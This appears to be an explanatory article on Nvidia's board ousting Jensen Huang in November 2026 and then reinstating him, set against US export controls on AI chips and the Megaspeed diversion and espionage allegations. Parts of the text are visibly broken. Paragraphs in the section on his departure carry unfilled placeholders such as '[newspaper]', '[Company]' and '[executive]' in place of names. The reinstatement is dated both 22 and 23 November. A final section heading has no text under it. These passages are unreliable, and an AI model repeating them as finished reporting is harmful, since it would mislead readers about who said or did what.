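# Nvidia's refusal to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026

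## Nvidia, its founder and US limits on chip sales to China

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips behind many of the most advanced AI systems. Jensen Huang co-founded it in 1993 and led it until 12 November 2026. Nvidia calls his departure a resignation, though some news reports call it an ouster. The company's chairman said on 17 November that the board did not intend to bring him back, but it reinstated him on 23 November.

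Much of the pressure on the board in between arose because Nvidia had grown enormous with Jensen Huang at its center, and because it needs the US government's permission to sell its best chips to some of the customers who want them most.

### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, which takes many small calculations of the same kind that the chip performs simultaneously. Training an AI model takes much the same arithmetic in far larger amounts. A developer runs thousands of GPUs together for weeks to train a large model, then needs more to run it for users.

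Few developers buy individual chips. Nvidia sells complete systems to cloud companies, which rent out time on them. The newest system in autumn 2026 was the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs into one machine. CoreWeave, Nebius and the cloud arms of Google, Microsoft and Oracle were already receiving it, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a digest of Nvidia's 17 November filing.

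AMD sells chips comparable to Nvidia's, and Google designs its own. But programmers have written much of their AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to another maker's hardware takes time and money. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) describes Nvidia as "the key provider of chips driving advanced AI models". That seems about right, because very few developers could quickly move all of their computing to other chips, though they could move some of it.

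Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, two weeks before the crisis began. This was about $1.3 billion a day, roughly double the figure of a year earlier. Net income was $65.3 billion. The data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue, or 93%. Of that, secwatch.observer lists $60.1 billion from "hyperscale" customers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses. The second group's spending had almost tripled in a year.

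Nvidia had also bet heavily on more growth. Its supply commitments, or promised purchases from manufacturers and other suppliers, had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang's fate hangs on Nvidia's board after overnight meeting*, valued the company at roughly $4 trillion.

### Huang's place in the company

Huang, 63, was president, chief executive and a director, and had run Nvidia for all of its 33 years. He owned around 3.6% of the shares, according to Stanciuc. At a company value of $4 trillion, that stake is worth about $140 billion.

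Huang's shareholding does not give him control of Nvidia. Other shareholders own more than 96% of the company, and under its bylaws a majority of the 11 directors could dismiss the chief executive. His shareholding alone would not have made him harder for the board to replace than any hired manager.

The way Huang ran Nvidia made him hard to replace. Stanciuc noted that he had dozens of direct reports and had made no succession plan. When a chief executive has five or six deputies, each in charge of a large part of the business, a board in a hurry can promote one of them. Nvidia's directors had many executives who each answered to Huang for something narrower, and presumably few people besides him who dealt regularly with the whole business.

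Nvidia announced on 12 November that Colette Kress, its finance chief, would also serve as interim chief executive. The board began searching inside and outside the company for a permanent successor. It also appointed Nvidia's first chair, Harvey Jones, an investor and former chief executive of Synopsys.

Jones was more hopeful in public. He pointed to an experienced leadership team and said that the board expected operations, customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption. He had some reason for this, because Kress had been finance chief since 2013 and Vera Rubin was already on its way to customers. But a new generation of chips takes years to design, so a few good quarters under someone else would mostly have reflected decisions that Huang had already made. Nobody could know in November how Nvidia would do without him, and the board had little evidence to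 judge by.

Some of what Huang did for Nvidia depended on his personal relationships rather than his job title. President Trump is an ally who has spoken with him frequently, according to The Straits Times. That relationship mattered more to Nvidia's core business than it would have at many companies, because the US government decides where Nvidia may sell.

### Which chips could go where

Export controls require a licence to sell certain goods to certain countries or buyers. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licence applications. The bureau says it is worried that China could use American chips to train AI systems that help with weapons design, espionage and cyberattacks. It has tightened the controls since October 2022, though "in fits and starts", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting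 GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest change by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

By autumn 2026 all of Nvidia's advanced AI chips needed a licence for China. What varied was the chance of getting one. On 8 December 2025 Trump had announced that Nvidia could ship the H200, a powerful chip though no longer its best, and a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 put this into practice. Under it the Bureau of Industry and Security considers applications case by case if the chip stays below two limits:

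- a total processing performance of 21,000, a score that multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on;
- a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of its memory.

The easier treatment covers the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's main Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200's, which exceed both limits. Huang would like that to change. When congressional investigators asked him about it on 1 December, he said that selling Blackwells to China would be good for America, according to excerpts in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

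Even H200 chips had to pass through the United States before they could go to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) required the Chinese buyer to have compliance procedures, including a way of screening its own customers, and required an independent US laboratory to test the product before export. Factories abroad make these chips, so they had to be imported for the test. According to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), the seller would presumably owe a 25% tariff on importation, under a measure that took effect on the same day as the rule.

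Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the policy, saying controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Critics in Congress, including the Republican chairmen of two House committees, consider chips in the wrong hands a danger to the United States and want tighter controls written into law.

It is unclear how much Nvidia sold under this policy. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) covers licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee made public on 19 November. The approvals covered 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved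 Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

A licence to sell chips does not prove that any were sold. Nvidia seems to have expected little revenue from such sales, since its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the following quarter included none from data-centre chips in China.

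### Sales to third countries

Rules for the rest of the world were looser but, for a long time, unclear. A company with a Chinese parent needed a licence wherever it took delivery. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it formally in place for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's lawyers say it was unclear during that time which parts still applied.

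In the summer of 2026, a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could in practice buy a thousand H200s without a US licence, as long as the seller had no reason to suspect a forbidden use. Sending the chips on to a buyer in Shenzhen would have been diversion, which was already against the rules. The company could instead keep the chips in Malaysia and rent their computing power to the same buyer over the internet.

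In November the bureau moved against both routes. It released a new rule on 15 November, three days after Huang's departure, and the rule took effect on 19 November. This was an "interim final rule", a form that lets an agency skip most of the usual process and that, as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains, agencies often keep for emergencies. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the text, which is an unusual thing for a Commerce Department agency to announce about its own rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

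To guard against diversion, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

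To restrict remote access, the rule requires a licence when the seller knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This applies to data centres anywhere in the world. "Significant" means a combined processing performance above 12 million. Fewer than 600 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling would reach that threshold, and large AI data centres hold many thousands. Data centres that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and it finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

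These changes came too late to govern the purchases at the centre of the Huang affair, which were made by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US authorities are investigating for suspected diversion. The new rule also does not settle what the old ones allowed. Several of the bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements are contestable, according to lawyers at Morrison Foerster.

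### Chronology, 8 November to 4 December 2026

The order of events in the days up to the reinstatement is based on Nvidia's announcements and the Associated Press account, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls off an unlikely comeback* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

- 8 November: Nvidia's board opens an independent investigation, citing reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. The reports concern Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive.
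- 8 November: Huang apologises to employees for having been unfaithful to his wife, in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*.
- 10 November: The independent directors hire the former prosecutor Joon H. Kim and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz to investigate, Nvidia announces.
- By 10 November: Trump says that the FBI is investigating, and praises Huang's work.
- 11 November: The *New York Times* reports a second relationship, with an executive who reported to Huang; the *Wall Street Journal* reports that Nvidia is preparing to remove him; the board meets late that day.
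- 12 November: Nvidia announces Huang's resignation.
- 13 November: Supporters start the "Stand with Jensen" petition.
- 15 November: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for a wholesale clear-out at Nvidia.
- 16 November: Trump says that he "would certainly not mind" Huang's reinstatement.
- 17 November: Huang writes on social media that he would be honoured to return if the board wanted him.
- 17 November: On the earnings call, Jones says that the board does not intend to reinstate him.
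- 17 November: House committee chairmen announce that Huang has agreed to a transcribed interview.
- 18 November: Nvidia holds a staff meeting.
- 19 November: The new export rule takes effect.
- 21–22 November: Trump posts that he hopes the board will rehire Huang, and speaks to Huang on the Sunday.
- 22 November: The board acts to reinstate Huang, by the date in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026).
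- 23 November: Nvidia announces that Huang is again president, chief executive and a director.
- 1 December: Two House committees question Huang under oath behind closed doors, for nearly 12 hours according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).
- 3 December: Huang testifies in public before a Senate committee, a date that follows from ABC News' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026).
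- 4 December: The House committees release the 253-page transcript of his interview.

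## How Huang left between 8 and 12 November

Nvidia's directors declared their confidence in Huang on Sunday 8 November. Four days later they announced that he had resigned.

### Before the first statement

The *New York Times* was first to report, on 29 October, that US authorities believed Alice Huang was a Chinese spy. She is a Chinese citizen who ran Megaspeed and is no relation of Jensen Huang, according to *What we know about the mystery woman* (Scribner, 2026). China denies the espionage claim.

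Most early coverage was vague about whether the two had been romantically involved. Bloomberg later reconstructed events inside Nvidia in an article that The Straits Times ran as *Whatever. I don't care* (2026). The article relies heavily on unnamed sources, and Huang could not be reached for comment. It reports that he told friends and colleagues he had not been unfaithful to his wife, and that he had been giving the same answer inside the company since late 2025. In one of his last interviews before resigning, he told Bloomberg News that his dealings with Alice Huang were "completely normal" and like those with other Chinese customers and executives.

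The directors were slow to act. Many were long-time investors in Nvidia, business partners or friends of Huang's, and they were reluctant even to comment on the reports.

On Friday 6 November, [newspaper] cited US officials who said the relationship had been romantic. [Company]'s general counsel then went to [the chief executive]'s house to confront him, and he confessed. [Article title] also reports the visit and says the general counsel asked whether the story was true.

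Most directors still did not want to take a public position. Teter, the general counsel and board secretary, told them they had to. This was his job, because a general counsel's client is the company rather than its chief executive.

### The memo and the board's statement

On 8 November Nvidia's board announced in a short statement that it was opening an independent investigation because of reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. A committee of independent directors would oversee it, with help from outside lawyers. The board wrote that it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, but that the inquiry would "examine all available information". It added that it "has confidence in Jensen and his leadership team".

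They wrote about Huang only as the target of somebody else's operation. They did not mention a relationship, or his earlier denials of one.

The chief executive dealt with that himself, in an email to all employees that the company posted the same day. "I was unfaithful to my wife," he wrote, and he offered no excuse. He said he had fallen short of his responsibility to colleagues, directors, partners and shareholders, and that he supported the investigation and would cooperate fully. He evidently expected to stay, because he described himself as fully committed to the company and promised to earn back people's confidence.

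In his admission, Huang did not name anyone or say how many relationships there had been, when they took place, or whether any involved Nvidia staff. He mentioned the "national security concerns raised in news reports" in a separate paragraph and did not connect them to his infidelity.

Huang's email did not say that he had had a romantic relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, but many journalists read it that way. Scribner, for example, wrote that he had admitted to such a relationship, while noting that he had not named the woman. This is a natural reading, because the email came two days after the *Financial Times* story, and Huang's reported confession to Teter supports it.

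The directors backed [executive] even though, if [news outlet]'s account is right, they presumably knew by that Sunday that the affair was real and that [executive] had denied it for about a year.

### What the independent directors promised on 10 November

On Tuesday 10 November, Nvidia released a one-sentence "Statement From the Independent Members of the NVIDIA Board". The independent directors had hired Joon H. Kim and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to carry out the "thorough and independent investigation" announced on Sunday. Kim formerly led the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan as acting US Attorney for the Southern District of New York.

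The directors set no deadline, did not list the questions Kim would try to answer, and did not promise to publish what he found.

They also did not repeat their confidence in Huang. This may mean little, since a notice about hiring lawyers would not usually include an endorsement. Still, Sunday's statement had come from the whole board, including Huang, while Tuesday's came only from the independent directors. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia counted every director except Huang as independent.

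A director can be independent in this sense and still be an old friend of the chief executive, because the test covers financial and employment ties. That was a good reason to bring in a former prosecutor, since outsiders would have had some trouble trusting a group of Huang's friends to investigate him.

### 11 November

On Wednesday the *New York Times* reported that Huang had also had a relationship with an Nvidia vice-president who reported directly to him. *The Business Times* also published the article, as *Jensen Huang said to have had relationship with Nvidia executive* (2026). The article cited five unnamed people who had worked at the company. Two of them said a video recorded in March showed the pair being affectionate, but the *New York Times* had not seen it.

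A reporter reached Huang by phone. According to Stanciuc, Huang said the newspaper should not be talking to him directly and hung up. He did not confirm or deny the report. Nvidia and the vice-president did not respond to requests for comment.

Five sources is a lot for a story like this, but colleagues often hear the same things from one another. The evidence would be stronger if each source knew about the relationship independently.

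The new allegation raised a different kind of problem for the board because a chief executive has power over the pay and promotion of the people who report to him. If he is in a relationship with one of them, the others can't be sure he treats them fairly, and that employee may not feel free to end it. Huang was known for looking at the compensation of even the most junior employees, according to The Straits Times.

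Nvidia tells employees in its code of conduct to "avoid situations where our actions create conflict", and gives personal relationships as one example. That wording, quoted by The Business Times, does not ban relationships outright. Many other companies have policies against relationships between managers and subordinates.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, thought the report would be hard for Huang to survive. He told CNBC that the directors would find it "much tougher" to keep Huang because the executive reported to him, as quoted in Inquisitr's *Nvidia board considers removing CEO Jensen Huang, Financial Times reports* (2026). But in the same interview he also credited Nvidia's position to decisions Huang had made ten years earlier.

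The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same day that Nvidia was preparing to remove Huang. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* also reports that the board had been preparing to oust him. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported that the directors were working with an outside firm to identify possible replacements. While the directors were meeting, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Fall as WSJ Reports Board Weighs CEO Jensen Huang’s Removal* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia's public position had not changed since Sunday.

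It is unclear when these preparations began. The *New York Times* had asked Nvidia for comment, so the company may well have known what the article would say before it appeared. That would help explain how the board went from backing Huang on Sunday to preparing to remove him by Wednesday. The directors may also have begun planning earlier, as a precaution, before deciding whether to remove him.

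They met remotely that evening and continued late into the night. The *Financial Times* and a Reuters source both said they were discussing whether Huang should keep his job. Nvidia announced no decision that night.

### The resignation

On the morning of Thursday 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. The directors thanked him for his "profound" contributions but gave no reason for his departure and did not mention the investigation. Martin (2026) noted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that the announcement did not quote Huang. A founder who leaves on good terms after 33 years would normally be quoted.

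US law did not require Nvidia to explain why Huang left. A listed company must report a chief executive's exit and its date to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, on a Form 8-K within four business days, but it does not have to give a reason. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must also describe the disagreement. That requirement would not cover a director who resigned over a personal scandal without such a disagreement.

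News reports called Huang's exit both a resignation and an ouster. Huang gave up his posts himself, and the reports do not describe a vote to dismiss him. But the directors left him no choice, according to The Straits Times, and a majority of them had the power to dismiss him. The company says he resigned, while the claim that he was ousted depends on what unnamed people told reporters about the meeting. Those people are probably right, because Huang is unlikely to have freely decided to leave on the same night that the board met to consider removing him, four days after he promised to win back his colleagues' trust.

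Resigning spared Huang from being a founder fired by his own board and meant the directors did not have to justify a dismissal. His resignation also took him off the board at once, which dismissing him as chief executive would not have done by itself.

By the end, Huang had stopped resisting. The Straits Times cites a person familiar with the situation who said Huang had begun to answer with phrases like "whatever" and "I don't care". This may be one person's impression of a very bad night, but it fits how quickly the matter ended.

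Kress had worked in finance at technology companies, including Cisco and Microsoft, for nearly 25 years before she joined Nvidia. The company kept its quarterly results on 17 November, so she had five days to prepare for an earnings call as both finance chief and interim chief executive. In an email to staff, she thanked them for their resilience during "an extraordinarily difficult period" and promised an all-hands meeting on 18 November.

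Nvidia had no chair while Huang was chief executive. With Jones as chair, the board had someone who could speak for it, including about Huang.

### How many relationships, and with whom

Later on 12 November, after the resignation, Reuters reported that two people familiar with the matter said Huang had had an intimate relationship with another Nvidia employee (*Former Nvidia CEO Huang had a relationship with a second employee*, The Korea Times, 2026). Reuters did not name the employee and tried unsuccessfully to reach her (*Second Nvidia employee intimately involved with ousted CEO Huang, sources say*, The Jerusalem Post).

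Published counts of the relationships differ mainly because of when they were written. On 12 November, Martin and Inquisitr counted two, one with Alice Huang and one with the vice-president. The Reuters report brought the total to three. The "second employee" in headlines was therefore the third woman. In *Jensen Huang Was Reportedly Fixated on Humiliation*, Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote on 20 November of affairs with "multiple" Nvidia staff, including a direct report, but she cited the same *New York Times* and Reuters articles, which together cover two employees.

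The evidence for the three is uneven:

| Reported relationship | First reported | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Huang | *Financial Times*, 6 November | US officials; later, accounts of Huang's confession to Teter |
| A vice-president who reported to Huang | *New York Times*, 11 November | Five people who had worked at Nvidia |
| Another Nvidia employee | Reuters, 12 November | Two people familiar with the matter |

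Huang's memo gives some support to the first row, although he did not name Alice Huang. It gives much less to the other two, because he wrote it before either report appeared and a single relationship would make every sentence in it true. It isn't evidence against them either, since he never wrote that there had been only one relationship.

It is also unclear whether the directors knew about the other employee when they met on 11 November. The Jerusalem Post attributes the resignation to the two relationships that were already public.

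### Why the board changed its mind

The directors gave no reason on 12 November, so the best evidence is the order of events. They supported Huang on Sunday, when the public allegations concerned Alice Huang, and forced him out within hours of a report about a subordinate. The simplest explanation is that they acted because of the relationship with the vice-president, or at least because of the report of it.

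Huang's lack of candour probably made matters worse. He had denied the affair with Alice Huang until his company's lawyer came to his house, and he then wrote a memo of apology that did not mention any relationship with staff. If the *New York Times* report was true, the directors had expressed their confidence in him without knowing something they would have wanted to know. They would also have had to wonder what else might come out, and whether they could believe him if he said there was nothing. This is an inference, since *The Straits Times* does not quote any director as giving dishonesty as the reason. But it is hard to see how dishonesty could have played no part, because the investigation the directors had just opened depended a good deal on Huang telling the truth about Alice Huang.

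Candour alone does not easily explain his departure, because the directors presumably knew about the year of denials when they kept him on 8 November. His friends on the board may have been willing to forgive one lie about an affair, especially when he had just confessed and apologised, but less willing after they read that there was more.

Huang was also becoming distracted. He had around 60 direct reports, and employees throughout the company emailed him their top five priorities so that he could check they were working on what he thought mattered. He normally replied immediately, at any hour, but The Straits Times reported that his replies slowed in his last days as chief executive. Nvidia was organised around Huang's attention, so it would suffer more than most companies if he remained distracted. A few days of slow email wouldn't justify removing a founder who had built a company worth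 trillions of dollars, but the directors had little reason to expect the scandal to end that soon.

Some later allegations about Huang's conduct are unlikely to explain the decision. Harrison Dupré summarises a *New York Times* report of 20 November in which Nvidia insiders claimed that Huang had humiliated and verbally abused staff. The alleged behaviour went back many years, so the directors had had plenty of earlier opportunities to act on it.

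### The Wachtell inquiry

The directors said they wanted Kim's inquiry to examine the reported foreign intelligence effort, and neither of their statements mentioned relationships with employees. News reports, including one from CBS News, often describe the inquiry as an investigation of Huang's affair. The directors' promise to examine all available information would have allowed Kim to look into those relationships too, particularly if they affected the reliability of Huang's account of other matters. It is not clear whether he did.

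Huang's resignation weakened the inquiry in one respect. A company can order its chief executive to hand over messages and sit for interviews, and dismiss him if he refuses. It has much less power over someone who has already left, though Huang had promised to cooperate.

The board reinstated him on 23 November, 13 days after the independent directors announced that they had hired Kim. That is very little time for an inquiry of this kind. Lawyers have to collect and read years of messages and travel records, then interview the people involved, and some of the evidence was presumably in Asia or held by US intelligence agencies. They may have been able to give the directors a preliminary view by then, but they are unlikely to have finished.

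The state of the inquiry in early December is unclear. On 8 November the directors had promised updates only "as appropriate", so Kim could complete his work without the public seeing his conclusions. His position had also become more awkward, because the directors who would receive his findings had now brought Huang back and would look foolish if the findings were bad. Their decision was already under scrutiny by 25 November, according to Oneindia's *Nvidia Board Joins Jensen Huang Under Scrutiny After Reinstating Embattled CEO* (2026).

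## The espionage claim and the chips sold to Megaspeed

Nvidia's board opened its inquiry on 8 November because of a reported foreign intelligence effort aimed at Huang. News coverage of that effort has tended to run together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence.
- Megaspeed, the company she led, diverted Nvidia chips to Chinese companies.
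- Her relationship with Huang helped Megaspeed to do so.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. A Chinese agent could run a legitimate cloud company, and most chip smugglers are presumably not spies. Even if Huang had an affair with someone whose company smuggled chips, he may not have helped the company do it.

### Alice Huang and her company

Alice Huang, who also uses the name Huang Le, reportedly has a background in journalism and finance, but little about her early career is certain. According to Scribner, the news agency AFP found an online profile listing jobs at the bank HSBC and the broadcasters CCTV and Hunan TV, but could not verify it. In the 2010s she worked at a Shanghai investment firm with ties to 7Road, a Chinese video game developer. In 2019 she sold 7Road a cloud business.

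Megaspeed started as 7Road's subsidiary in Singapore and took its present name in March 2023. Alice Huang became managing director, and her company became the sole owner. Swiftdata bought Megaspeed in November 2023, and she and another director soon resigned. Much of this history comes from documents compiled by Tesari AI, a national security startup.

The changes in ownership matter because a Chinese parent company would have brought Megaspeed under the licence rules, so investigators would want to know who really controlled it after the sale.

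On paper, Alice Huang had left by the end of 2023. Employees told the *Wall Street Journal* that she kept running the business, and one told Culper Research, a firm that bets against the shares of companies it criticises, that she was "actually still our boss". The employees were probably right. US officials called her the chief executive when they described interviewing her in June 2025. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that Megaspeed told the Associated Press she left on 30 August 2025. Staying on to manage a company after selling it is not improper, but Megaspeed's list of directors evidently did not reliably show who was in charge.

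Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner in 2023 and then bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Scribner. When Congress questioned him, Huang put the total at "a few billion dollars". If each GPU cost $30,000 to $40,000, including its share of the surrounding equipment, $4.8 billion would have bought roughly 120,000 to 160,000 of them, enough to fill several large data centres.

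In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia took in about as much money every four days as Megaspeed had spent on its chips. Nvidia was smaller when Megaspeed was buying, but it could have managed without this customer.

### Whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence

The *New York Times* has reported that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, recruited Alice Huang. She was supposedly meant to gather information about Jensen Huang and influence his views on selling AI chips to Chinese companies. Scribner adds that it is unclear what she told Beijing or whether she learned anything useful from him.

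The newspaper later added that US intelligence reports indicate she was in contact with an officer of the ministry from early 2025 to mid-2026, according to a summary in ChinaTechNews.com's *Alice Huang was in touch with Chinese spy agency while romancing Jensen* (2026). She was allegedly having an affair with Huang at the time. US agencies reportedly also gathered evidence about one of her business partners, Kang Wei. Tom's Hardware's *US intelligence believes Jensen Huang had romantic relationship with Chinese spy* says the agencies believe this was a "honeypot" operation, in which an agent uses romance or sex to get close to a target.

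The number of articles repeating the claim is not much of a guide to how well supported it is. *Who is Alice Huang, Chinese Executive Accused of Spying on Nvidia CEO?* (2026), an AFP profile in Deccan Chronicle, credits the recruitment story to the *New York Times*, and TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* credits US officials. These accounts may all come from a handful of people describing intelligence reports that the public cannot read. Those people may well have described the reports accurately, but US officials were also arguing among themselves about chip sales to China, and a story about a Chinese spy close to Nvidia's chief executive would have suited those who wanted fewer sales.

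Being in contact with an intelligence officer is also different from working for one. Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and an executive who buys billions of dollars' worth of American chips is an obvious person for an officer to call. Someone who answers because refusing would be dangerous is a security risk to anyone she is close to, whether or not she agreed to spy. The claim that she was in contact with an officer is fairly specific, with an agency and approximate dates, and American agencies are good at finding out about such contact. It is much harder to know what she was asked to do and whether she did it.

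Attorney General Todd Blanche said at a press conference that the Justice Department has not concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese spy (Reuters, *US Justice Department has not concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy*, 13 November 2026). He also said that "of course" the FBI was investigating the reports (The Jerusalem Post, *US Justice Department hasn't concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy*).

This need not contradict what the intelligence officials reportedly believe. Analysts can judge that something is probably true from intercepted messages or a single informant, while prosecutors have to consider what they could prove beyond reasonable doubt with evidence they are willing to show in court. Blanche did not clear her either, since an open investigation is a good reason not to have reached a conclusion.

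China denies the allegation. Jensen Huang says he never thought Alice Huang was a spy. She has apparently not replied publicly, and ChinaTechNews.com reports that nobody has seen her in public since the scandal broke.

### Shipping chips and renting them out

A cloud company is a convenient cover for diversion because it has a legitimate reason to buy tens of thousands of GPUs, whereas a furniture maker that ordered 10,000 would attract attention. It can also truthfully say that demand is growing and that it has many customers it would rather not name.

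In the supposed method, the company orders chips for a data centre in a country where delivery needs no licence, and after they arrive, some go on to a buyer in China, perhaps through another company and under a different description. The seller knows the order and the delivery address, but doesn't automatically know what happens to the machines six months later. To find out, someone has to carry out what officials call an end-use check, which means visiting the data centre, counting the machines and comparing their serial numbers with the sales records.

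Export controls mostly apply to the movement of goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires licences for an "export", a "reexport" from one foreign country to another, or a "transfer" to a new user or use within the same country. Sending a rack of GPUs from Malaysia to China is a reexport, but selling a Chinese customer time on that rack is not, because the rack hasn't moved or changed hands.

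Renting was therefore lawful in many cases until the November rule restricted it. News reports that Chinese companies "got access" to Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia could refer to renting or smuggling. Critics of the old rules thought the distinction made little sense because the customer gets much the same computing either way. But the owner can cut off a customer who rents, whereas smuggled chips are very hard to get back.

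### Whether Megaspeed diverted chips

The US government gave its side in a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), which the Justice Department posted on the morning of 17 November. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, Commerce agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

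The departments did not say what the inspectors found. Those findings would be more informative than anything in the public record. If nearly all of the machines were in place, that would be strong evidence against large-scale diversion, whereas a large shortfall would be hard to explain innocently. A single visit might not have settled whether machines were diverted, since Megaspeed had affiliates in several countries.

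*美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) summarises reports by the *New York Times* and Bloomberg that Commerce halted its inquiry or handed it over after Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, contacted investigators in August 2025. Teter reportedly mentioned Kessler, the bureau's head, and said that a senior official had agreed to the contact. Commerce officials told the *New York Times* that the senior official had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in the case. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), however, Commerce paused the inquiry because the Justice Department asked it to.

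These accounts may fit together. The Justice Department may have asked for the pause because it was worried about a suspect's supplier talking to investigators, or it may simply have wanted one team in charge of a criminal case. The joint statement does not settle this. In it, the departments said they wanted to correct "inaccurate information", but they did not identify the reports they thought were wrong or mention Teter or a pause. In Nvidia's favour, the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed by August, so Teter was presumably not trying to protect an active account.

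On 23 November, hours after Nvidia announced Huang's reinstatement, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence for any item covered by US export rules. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains that officials will review applications with a presumption of denial. The other six companies, which include Swiftdata, are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

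The bureau cited the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Its regulations allow it to list a company if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities against US national security. The bureau used the third and weakest ground. It may have had no proof of past diversion, or wanted to avoid saying anything that could complicate the criminal case.

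It is also unclear how many chips the government suspects Megaspeed of diverting. Tom's Hardware reports that the company is accused of smuggling $2 billion worth, about two-fifths of its reported purchases. The bureau did not say which chips, if any, reached unauthorised users. Singapore police opened their own investigation in October 2025 into suspected violations of local law but did not disclose the specific offences.

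Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that it complies with US and local law, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It has hired outside lawyers to investigate internally, and says that the reports about its business lack verifiable evidence. Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the blacklisted companies, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to a Reuters account that Bot Mutiny relays. Alibaba said that it would use every legal avenue to protect its rights and that Apex had never diverted controlled chips. Its denial does not address whether Apex rented computing power, which might have been lawful. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that investigations were continuing and that he did not want companies to use his country to evade US controls.

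The case that Megaspeed diverted chips is considerably stronger than the public case that Alice Huang was a spy. Named agencies in two countries have acted on the diversion claim over more than two years. But in late November there were still no reports of charges against Megaspeed, although the Justice Department said in the joint statement that it had charged 17 defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations. Either the department lacks the evidence to charge anyone at Megaspeed, or gathering it from abroad is taking a long time.

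### Whether the relationship helped

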